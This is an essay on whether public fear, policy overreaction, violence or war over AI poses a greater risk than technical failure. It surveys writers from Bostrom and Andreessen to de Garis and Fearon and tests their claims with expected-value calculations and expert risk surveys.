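# Human irrationality and public reaction as a source of risk from advanced AI

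## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Reaction risk is the risk of harm from how people, firms or states respond to artificial intelligence (AI), or to what they believe about it. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about technical failure, meaning an accident, a loss of human control, or misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend). Some commentators think reaction risk is greater than the risk from technical failure.

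The columnist Jason Riley makes the claim in his title, *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*. In *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis likens fears about AI to the seventeenth-century belief in witchcraft, which many experts of the time endorsed. He thinks rules against harms nobody has yet observed will block useful products. Both writers assume the technical danger is small.

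### Four versions of the claim

People make at least four different claims under this heading, and evidence for one of them need not support the rest.

Riley and Lewis argue that fear leads voters and officials to ban, delay or distort useful AI, which harms people by depriving them of benefits such as medicines or higher incomes.

Another claim is that fear causes violence or war. Someone may attack a laboratory they believe is about to end the world. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may strike while it still can. Strategists call this a preventive attack.

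A third group of writers worries that people will react too little or fail to act together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, even though they fear a catastrophe. It presents this as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result none of them wants. A company that stops alone gives up its position, and the danger remains because its rivals continue.

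Finally, some hold that technologists are bad at predicting how everyone else will respond to AI. Technologists here are the people who build, fund or professionally study AI, including AI safety researchers. Bad predictions can do harm because technologists rely partly on them to decide what to release, whom to warn and which laws to ask for.

### Three senses of "irrational"

Writers on all four subjects call the public, or the industry, irrational, and they use the word for quite different faults.

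People who call the public irrational sometimes mean that it holds false beliefs. For example, residents might block a data center because they think it gives off nuclear radiation.

People can respond badly to a risk even when they are right that it exists. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives an example from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks. Shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. The operators were right that reactors can fail, but their response meant that reactors spent more time in these phases.

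Sometimes nobody makes a mistake, but individually sensible acts together produce a bad result. The race between AI companies is the standard example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, yet his company still builds advanced models. More information about the danger would not change that choice much, since he already believes in it, but an agreement that also bound his rivals might. It therefore matters which problem a writer has in mind, because information can correct a false belief but does little to fix a bad plan and even less to stop a race.

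### How people judge unfamiliar risks

Few people judge a hazard by its expected death toll alone. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated hazardous activities and technologies. Two groups of traits do much to explain the ratings. The first, dread, includes seeming uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, includes being new, hard to observe or slow to show effects. In such surveys, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every trait, while people saw X-rays, which also use radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded. An AI system that escapes human control has much the same profile as nuclear power, so strong public fear of it would be unsurprising, however likely or unlikely such an escape is.

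One person's fear can then strengthen another's. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread because repetition makes it seem more plausible, a process it calls an availability cascade. The process usually starts with a striking event. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic, and the event gives them an example. Those with little information of their own then take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. Others go along in public, whatever they privately think, because they would lose approval by dissenting. Each person who repeats the belief makes the example easier to recall, and activists, companies or officials with an agenda can speed up the process.

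Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements there and reported that they posed no threat. Alarming newspaper stories and a door-to-door campaign by a resident, Lois Gibbs, had far more effect than the agency's report. People who questioned the evidence of illness were accused of helping a cover-up. By 1980 President Carter had ordered the relocation of hundreds of families, and Congress had passed a national clean-up law with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later health studies found nothing abnormal among the residents.

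The theory has become popular in the technology industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years, and he opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep people alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein are less one-sided. They don't think it is irrational to rely on others when one knows little, or to care about one's reputation, and they credit some cascades with forcing attention onto problems that society had long neglected. They also describe local cascades, which stay inside one place or one circle of activists. The mechanism isn't limited to laypeople, so a cascade could also run through a community of AI researchers, and it could spread complacency as easily as alarm. The legal scholar Dan Kahan disputes Sunstein's wider view of public fear as error.

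Kasperson and colleagues tried to fit such findings into a single framework, the social amplification of risk. Scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends pass on signals about a hazard and strengthen or weaken them. People's responses then have further effects, which others notice and respond to in turn. The accident at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody through radiation, but it devastated the utility that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power.

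How far a signal spreads depends partly on what people think it reveals. A small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm a whole country because people see it as a sign that nobody is in control, while a train wreck with many deaths may disturb few people beyond the victims' families and friends because people understand trains. Kasperson and colleagues also list officials who resign on grounds of conscience as a strong signal. The public warnings by former Anthropic safety researchers that ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported in September are close to that.

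The framework also covers underreaction. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts as serious hazards that the public largely ignored in the 1980s. A society can overreact to one danger and underreact to another at the same time, so fears of public panic about AI do not necessarily contradict fears of public indifference.

### A test for overreaction

Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, but anyone who claims the public is overreacting needs a baseline. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines a policy overreaction as one whose social costs, objective or perceived, bring no offsetting benefits, and treats it as both a fact and a matter of interpretation. The factual part is a simple calculation of whether the benefits offset the costs.

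Let B be the full cost of a restriction on AI and L the loss if a catastrophe happens. Let p be the chance of that catastrophe without the restriction and p′ the chance with it. The restriction is an overreaction only if

B > (p − p′) × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm that the restriction prevents. Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution brings hazards of its own, so B has to include any new dangers that the restriction creates.

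Suppose, with invented figures, that a restriction delays medical advances and so causes 5 million deaths, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. On average, the restriction saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0625 percentage points, or one in 1,600. Cutting the chance from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives on average and justify the restriction, but cutting it only to 4.99% would save 800,000, which is too few. If the chance was below 0.0625% to begin with, the restriction is an overreaction even if it removes the danger completely.

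The cost of restricting AI also depends on the gains one expects from it. Riley relies on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add roughly 1% to the world economy over a decade. If that is right, slowing AI down costs little, and fear-driven policy can hardly be the biggest risk from AI unless the technical risk is even smaller. The case against restriction is stronger for those who expect larger gains.

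The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is one of them. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent most of those deaths. On the generous assumption that it would prevent all of them from its first day, the break-even points for a delay look like this:

| Delay | Lives lost | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
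|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.1 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 3.9 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.8 percentage points |

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

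The figure depends on Bostrom's deliberate choice to count only people alive today. He acknowledges that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about L, so the test involves interpretation.

### Why the answer depends on technical risk

The claim that public reaction is the greater risk compares the expected harm from that reaction with the expected harm from technical failure, which is the probability of failure (p) times the number of deaths it would cause (L). If p is 5% and L is 8 billion, the expected toll of technical failure is 400 million deaths. Bad laws, riots and wars over AI would have to do more harm than that, on average, to be the greater risk. If p is 0.01%, the expected toll falls to 800,000, and one medium-sized war could exceed it.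 Studies of public behavior can't settle the comparison by themselves because it also depends on p and L.

Nobody knows p. Insiders call their personal estimates p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method can determine the figure, and that some people use it to mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Under the table's assumptions, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.8 percentage points for its benefits to match its harms. That is impossible at the median, where the whole risk is only 5%, and at the mean it would require cutting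 the risk roughly in half.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers to surveys of this kind have ranged from 0% to 100%, and that estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, differ from those of specialists by about a factor of ten. The study also asked 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%, with most answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than the experts do, but their agreement adds little evidence because they learned from much of the same text.

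Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the risk of smaller disasters. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked both groups for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The two groups disagree about how likely a serious accident is to lead to the end of humanity.

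That dispute seems to be about forecasts and causes rather than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments about existential risk that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that these were the main differences between optimists and pessimists. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle narrow such differences, although guests on one podcast are a small sample of the field.

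The test also requires p′, the chance that remains under a restriction, which far fewer people have tried to estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to providing an estimate. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, only five risks remained above 10%. So experts think precautions work. But a catastrophe in that study could mean 1 million deaths or a purely financial loss of $100 billion. Lowering the chance of 1 million deaths by five percentage points saves 50,000 lives on average, far too few to justify the invented restriction that led to 5 million deaths.

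Public reaction also affects technical risk, because a response to AI can raise or lower p. Alarm may push companies to test their systems more carefully. It may also lead a government to rush its own AI into service before a rival does, and if that system then escapes control, the reaction will have caused a technical failure. Kasperson and colleagues described similar feedback in older technologies, where protesters who block a road near a waste site can cause another accident, and an accident can inspire a disgruntled worker to commit sabotage. Bostrom, who favors a short pause just before full deployment in many of his scenarios, warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In that case p′ would be higher than p, and the pause would be an overreaction even if it had no other drawbacks.

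Researchers can still test parts of the claim without knowing p. They can observe whether people panic when warned of a disaster, count attacks on AI companies, and compare technologists' forecasts of public opinion with poll results. But judging whether a law is too strict, or whether someone's silence is too complacent, always requires an estimate of the technical danger, even if the writer does not state one.

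## The view that fear will stop or distort AI

Riley and Lewis oppose fear-driven restrictions on a technology they think is fairly safe. Bostrom thinks AI is very dangerous, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make extinction by AI a serious subject. He still worries that fear could stop AI permanently. His argument is harder to dismiss than theirs because it doesn't depend on a low estimate of the technical risk.

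### Bostrom's permafrost

Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd interviewed Bostrom in late 2023, soon after a global AI summit in Britain and a White House executive order on AI. Bostrom told her it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he believes every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He had started to worry about what he called a permafrost, in which AI becomes so stigmatized that nobody can say anything good about it and something close to a permanent ban follows. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier.

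The speed of the change in opinion worried Bostrom. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary that includes a fuller transcript, reports him saying that if the public and policymakers kept changing their minds at the past year's rate for a few more years, the world would more or less arrive at a permanent ban. He said that people like to move in herds, and he compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can control finely. A ban might also outlast the mood behind it, because tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship could lock in the orthodoxy of the time.

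Bostrom then argued that waiting is itself dangerous, because other technologies could also kill everyone. He named advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). If those two come before AI, humanity has to survive all three in turn. If AI comes first and humanity survives it, he expects the AI to handle the other two.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let b, n and a be the chances that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI cause extinction when AI comes last, and let a′ be the chance that AI does so when it comes first. AI first is the safer order if

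1 − a′ > (1 − b) × (1 − n) × (1 − a)

Suppose that b and n are 5% each and a is 10% (these figures are invented). The right-hand side is then about 81%, so developing AI first is safer as long as a′ stays below about 19%. Hurrying could therefore nearly double the risk from AI and still be worthwhile. Bostrom accepts that hurrying has a drawback, and has said that people need some time to prepare for AI.

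The limit for a′ depends on how thoroughly superintelligence would remove the other dangers. If it only halved each of them, the limit would fall from 19% to about 15%. AI might also bring the other dangers closer. In the same interview, Bostrom said he hoped developers would test new systems before release to check that they don't help people make biological weapons.

The calculation compares building AI early with building it late, so it doesn't cover a permafrost, in which AI is never built. On the same invented figures, a world that never built AI would have a 90% chance of surviving biotechnology and nanotechnology, which is higher than its chance of survival if it built AI last. To show that a permanent ban is bad, Bostrom needs his other premises, that a world without superintelligence misses nearly everything worth having and that civilization is unlikely to stay on track for the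 thousand years that a very cautious society might wait.

Some people who wanted faster progress took the interview to mean that Bostrom had come over to their side. One of them, Jordan Chase-Young, announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. Read had asked Bostrom whether he did, and Bostrom said yes, explaining that the problem was finally getting attention after decades of neglect. But he also said that AI was more dangerous than most people had realized, and that the best level of concern was slightly higher than the level in 2023. He was warning about a possible future overreaction.

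Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, replied that the risk of overshooting is real but that underreaction is far more likely and would do far more harm. He had written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would regard never building advanced AI as the worst catastrophe in history. The two sides agree about how bad a permafrost would be but disagree about how likely it is. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance above 1% and, if civilization lasts a few more decades, below 10%, and expresses doubt that societies lock themselves into anything for very long.

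Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing argues from different premises. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people can avoid harm by refusing to play, whereas everyone now alive will die without much better medicine.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety research during a delay, and for the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Under these models, a high chance of catastrophe is still often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off moves the best launch date even earlier. Bostrom calls a fast approach followed by a short final pause "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

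The paper does not address the 2023 question of how humanity can best survive. Bostrom had also planned to work out the timing that would minimize extinction risk, but he dropped that part because the text was already long. He warns that the best timeline all things considered depends on factors the paper leaves out. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerationism (the view that AI development should go faster), a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

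Bostrom's plan also fits badly with his view of the public. Somebody would have to stop every leading developer just before deployment and let them resume soon afterwards, which takes the fine control he thinks a frightened society lacks.

### The recurring technology panic

Other writers start from the history of technology. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages:

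- **Trusting Beginnings:** Only inventors and specialists know the technology. Critics start to warn about harms that they have to imagine, because hardly anyone is using it yet.
- **Rising Panic:** Journalists, politicians and the industries under threat repeat the warnings, until only the most outrageous claims get attention.
- **Deflating Fears:** People use the technology, find it useful and stop believing the critics.
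- **Moving On:** The predicted disaster never comes, and the critics turn to a newer technology.

Grady and Castro's examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders. In 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. The American musicians' union feared that records would put its members out of work and banned them from recording in 1942, yet live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. In 1916 Herbert Samuel, Britain's Home Secretary, blamed films for a rise in juvenile delinquency, but in 1932, back in the same office, he told Parliament that cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and advised lawmakers to delay any new rules aimed at it until the fourth.

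Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, had made a similar case ten years earlier in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, often on behalf of children. Thierer worries mainly that it can lead to rules requiring inventors to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. The losses from such rules are hard to see, because nobody misses a product that never existed. He would rather let people experiment, and deal with harms as they appear.

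In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben tried to explain why panics about technology recur. In the 1940s adults worried that children were addicted to radio dramas, and the same worry came back with television, video games and social media. In her account, politicians under pressure from an alarmed public turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start almost from scratch. Good evidence takes years, and by then the public is worrying about something newer. Orben wants research that produces useful answers sooner, and she doesn't conclude that the technologies are harmless. Grady and Castro instead recommend waiting for the fear to pass.

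Andreessen made this argument most forcefully in a 2023 essay for a16z, his venture capital firm. He writes that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, with no evolved drive to survive and no goals of its own. He expects AI to improve nearly everything people care about, so he considers developing it a moral obligation.

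Andreessen concedes that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. If people panic about nearly every new technology, safe or dangerous, then a panic is weak evidence either way. The history of such panics is a good reason to discount public alarm as a sign of danger, but it has much less bearing on the technical arguments about AI, which don't depend on that alarm.

The novels, records and films on the list could offend people or put them out of work, but nobody had a serious argument that they might kill everyone. The list also leaves out asbestos and leaded gasoline, which proved as harmful as their critics warned. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites more frightening predictions and says that all of them proved wrong, including a 1964 forecast of an age of famine and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. It compares the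 pandemic warning with the 7 million deaths from Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was too high but a good deal closer than the essay implies.

Another reason the record of past warnings of human extinction contains only failures is that nobody would be left to record one that came true.

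Grady and Castro themselves write that some feared harms never happened because society and markets adapted to prevent them. The musicians' union, for example, gave up its recording ban in return for royalties for its members. Such adaptation happens while people are still worried, so a government that waited for the last stage would take no part in it. They also write that policymakers were unlikely to do much about the earlier technologies, but then describe heavy film censorship in the United States and Britain.

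The cycle predicts that fear will fall as people get used to the technology. It hadn't done so by September 2026, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, calls that a sea change in less than a year, but the December 2025 poll he compares it with asked a different question, about data centers. Defenders of the cycle can answer that the panic hasn't peaked yet, but they could give that answer indefinitely because the theory sets no length for any stage. Andreessen's complaint that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis also applies to the cycle.

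Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, writes that for more than ten years the people who warned about AI predicted its progress well, while those who called it a hoax or a bubble were repeatedly wrong. That is a good answer to anyone who says AI will soon stop improving. It doesn't answer Andreessen or Bostrom, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful. A good record of predicting what AI systems can do also doesn't show that someone can predict whether they will kill people, and nobody has yet had the chance to build a record on that question.

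### Fear as a route to power

A third argument is that public fear of AI will benefit the leading AI companies. Andreessen's a16z essay borrows an idea that economists drew from Prohibition in the United States. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers stood to make money from a ban. He argues that the bootleggers usually win in such alliances. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but the big banks shaped the resulting law and are now much larger. He expects AI rules to protect a cartel of leading companies in the same way, even if the sincere reformers are right about the danger.

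Andreessen doesn't think fear can stop AI everywhere. He writes that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published code, so a real ban would need a world government that watched every computer. His greatest worry is that fear will hold back the West while China takes the lead. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* criticizes people who switch between saying that nobody can stop AI and that fear might easily stop it, whichever is more convenient. If Andreessen is right about how hard a ban would be, a permafrost is very unlikely, and fear does its damage by changing who builds AI and on what terms.

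Critics hostile to the industry share his suspicion of the leading companies. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have usually come from people who use it to gather wealth and power. They argued that the industry leaders who signed were in the best position to do this, and that the rules those leaders proposed against rogue AI would strengthen their position further. They added that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once.

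Their conclusion is almost the opposite of Andreessen's. They want governments to act on the harm AI already does, take precautions against future harm, and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superintelligent systems. Narayanan later developed the view with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as a separate species.

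Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir, thinks the danger is a tyrannical state. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising safety through a global government. He had Bostrom in mind early on and, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, has called Bostrom the Antichrist more than once.

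Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, uses documents to make a similar case in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026). She begins with a 2019 talk in which Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that destroys any civilization that makes it. He suggested that the only real way to avoid drawing one might be to monitor everybody all the time, though he admitted that this had huge problems and risks. Weiss-Blatt then turns to a paper that MIRI published in June 2026 on how governments could enforce a ban on research toward superintelligence. It lists 28 possible methods, including polygraph tests, sting operations, software that monitors employees, and inspection of what people type into AI systems. She writes that scientists would work under permanent suspicion and never know which colleague was an informant.

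Listing possible methods does not mean planning to use all of them, but she points to a real difficulty. A ban on dangerous experiments has to be more intrusive when they need less hardware, because an inspector can find a large data center from outside, while policing research means looking into offices, notebooks and conversations.

Leaving AI unrestricted carries a similar danger. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that governments have long been able to collect everyone's messages but have lacked the staff to read them. AI could work out what each citizen thinks of the leader and write propaganda to suit them, which might make a regime impossible to overthrow. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the powers needed to restrict AI with the powers AI would give whoever controls it.

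Andreessen and Thiel both have money at stake. Andreessen ends his essay by saying his firm is thrilled to back as many AI builders as it can, and Palantir sells AI software to governments and companies. Lighter regulation would probably benefit both men. Andreessen holds that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By the same standard, an investor with a financial reason to be calm about AI deserves equal suspicion, though a financial interest on either side doesn't make an argument false.

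### The alarm of September 2026

These arguments became prominent again after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Some critics objected mainly to the tone of the discussion that followed. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) considers anxiety about AI rational but calls that discussion absurd and irresponsible.

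In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), the American writer Michael Lind goes further and argues that governments hardly need new laws. He points out that President Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden and seldom agrees with Trump, had both just said that existing law applies to dangerous AI. He adds that AI consists of separate tools for medicine, commerce, communications and defense, each field with its own rules, so there is no "one" AI to regulate.

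Khan supports Lind's position less than he suggests. In the post he quotes, she also says that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws." Existing law also works largely by punishing harm after it has happened. The threat of punishment can deter a company from selling a defective product, but no court would remain to punish anyone after human extinction. Lind's position is sound if the serious risks are ordinary ones, such as fraud or faulty medical software, so his conclusion depends on a low estimate of the technical danger.

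The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (2026) draws on the comparison with Covid to argue that mistakes are less likely to be corrected when a state acts to prevent a catastrophe. Officials can present failures as necessities, make others bear the consequences and cite security as a reason for secrecy. They can also use possible future harms to justify real powers today. Emergency rules on AI might lead to the same problems, since if no catastrophe happened, nobody could easily show that the rules had been unnecessary.

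Covid can also serve as a warning against complacency, since many people dismissed it in its first weeks. RealClearWorld (2026) attacked a writer who had used it that way in February, arguing that he described no mechanism of harm beyond job losses. The complaint is reasonable, but the two uses of the analogy are compatible, because people can underestimate a threat at first and then accept bad rules once they are frightened.

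In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball blames technology companies for the story that AI could cause human extinction. He argues that they have spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In his view, their warnings flatter them, because only a genius could build something so dangerous. Journalists and politicians have few resources for questioning scientists, so they let the industry set the terms of the debate. His example is a BBC interviewer who could only gasp when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

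In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken the risk seriously, answers charges of this kind. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology. Several of the loudest critics gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

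This evidence counts heavily against a deliberate marketing plot. It is weaker against Ball, who says the companies now seem to believe their own myth, so their sincerity doesn't contradict his account. His own list of earlier warnings weakens his account more, because it includes Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the leaders of MIRI, none of whom ran an AI company. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI was founded. The industry may have spread the story and profited from it, but it did not invent it. Even if it had, people would still have to examine the probabilities that Ball wants to set aside, because a danger that a company exaggerates for its own benefit can still be real.

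## The view that fear will lead to violence or war

Hugo de Garis predicts in *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book and a shorter paper of 2008, that people will fight a world war over whether to create superintelligent machines, and that billions will die. He was then starting to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. He told Vice that people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart, and will fight each other. He rejects the story in which the machines attack humanity.

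### The artilect war

An artilect, short for artificial intellect, is a machine trillions of trillions of times as capable as a human mind. De Garis expects three camps to form. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so as something like a religion. Terrans want to prevent this, because artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and De Garis expects Terrans to treat them as Cosmists.

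In his account of how the war begins, robots get smarter every year, the debate spreads from specialists to the public, and political parties form around the three positions. As alarm grows, assassins kill the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and saboteurs burn robot factories. The Terrans then seize the world government that he expects to exist by mid-century and begin a purge meant to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists, who expected this and armed themselves, strike back with late twenty-first-century weapons.

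The Terrans strike first because they think their chances get worse with time. People can destroy the factories and laboratories while artilects are still weak, but they would lose any fight against strong ones. Terrans who wait for proof that artilects are dangerous may get it too late to act on it.

De Garis writes that the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. By the test for overreaction, a purge that killed 5 million people would be expected to save as many lives as it took if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 1,600, so people who took the danger even slightly seriously could convince themselves it was justified. But their calculation would leave out the Cosmists fighting back. A war that killed 3 billion people would have to cut the chance of extinction by 37.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it took. The calculation also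 treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them, which most moral codes reject.

The forecast of billions of deaths comes from a graph of the death tolls of major wars. It has four points: 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50–100 million for the Second, and billions for the artilect war. The last point is the forecast itself, so only three are real wars. Exponential growth through those three does reach billions by the 2080s, but other wars don't fit the pattern. By most estimates the Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War. De Garis is also inconsistent in his other figures. He puts political deaths in the twentieth century at about 300 million in the paper and about 200 million in an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential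 Exterminators?*. A war could still kill billions because of the weapons available, but the curve does not explain those.

De Garis also cites the votes he holds at the end of his talks, when he asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The result is usually between 40/60 and 60/40, and he thinks so even a split will make the conflict more bitter. But these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just heard his case, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. De Garis himself noticed that most of them were, like him, highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people seldom kill for one side of a question.

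A few determined people can carry out assassinations and sabotage without wide support, and there were anti-AI attacks in April 2026. A world war, however, requires armies, which belong to states. De Garis's camps cut across states, so his scenario requires a world government for the Terrans to capture. Yet he also expects the American and Chinese defense ministries to become Cosmist, because neither can let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. That rivalry seems hard to reconcile with a single world government. He compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, but those ideologies became so dangerous largely because powerful states adopted them.

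His sequence of events has not always ended in war on Earth. In Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), which summarizes an interview with *Wired* magazine, the Cosmists escape from a planet that the Terrans dominate.

### Why a government might attack early

The Terrans' reason for striking early makes more sense when the two sides are governments that already have armies. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments go to war even when they take its harms into account. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach it. The first is that each side has secrets about its strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about them. The second, which he calls a commitment problem, is that one side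 will have reason to break the settlement later and no higher authority can enforce it.

A preventive attack can happen because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. It would gladly make that promise to avoid being attacked today, but its rival knows that it will demand more once it is strong. Fearon argues that the weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

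A simplified version with a single decision shows when attacking pays. Two states dispute something worth 1. The weakening state would win a war now with probability p1 and a war later with probability p2. War costs the weakening state c and its rival k. Attacking now is worth p1 − c on average. If the weakening state waits, the most its rival would ever concede is p2 + k, because the rival would rather fight than give up more than that. So attacking beats even the best possible peace when

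p1 − p2 > c + k

The chance of winning has to fall by more than the combined cost of the war to both sides.

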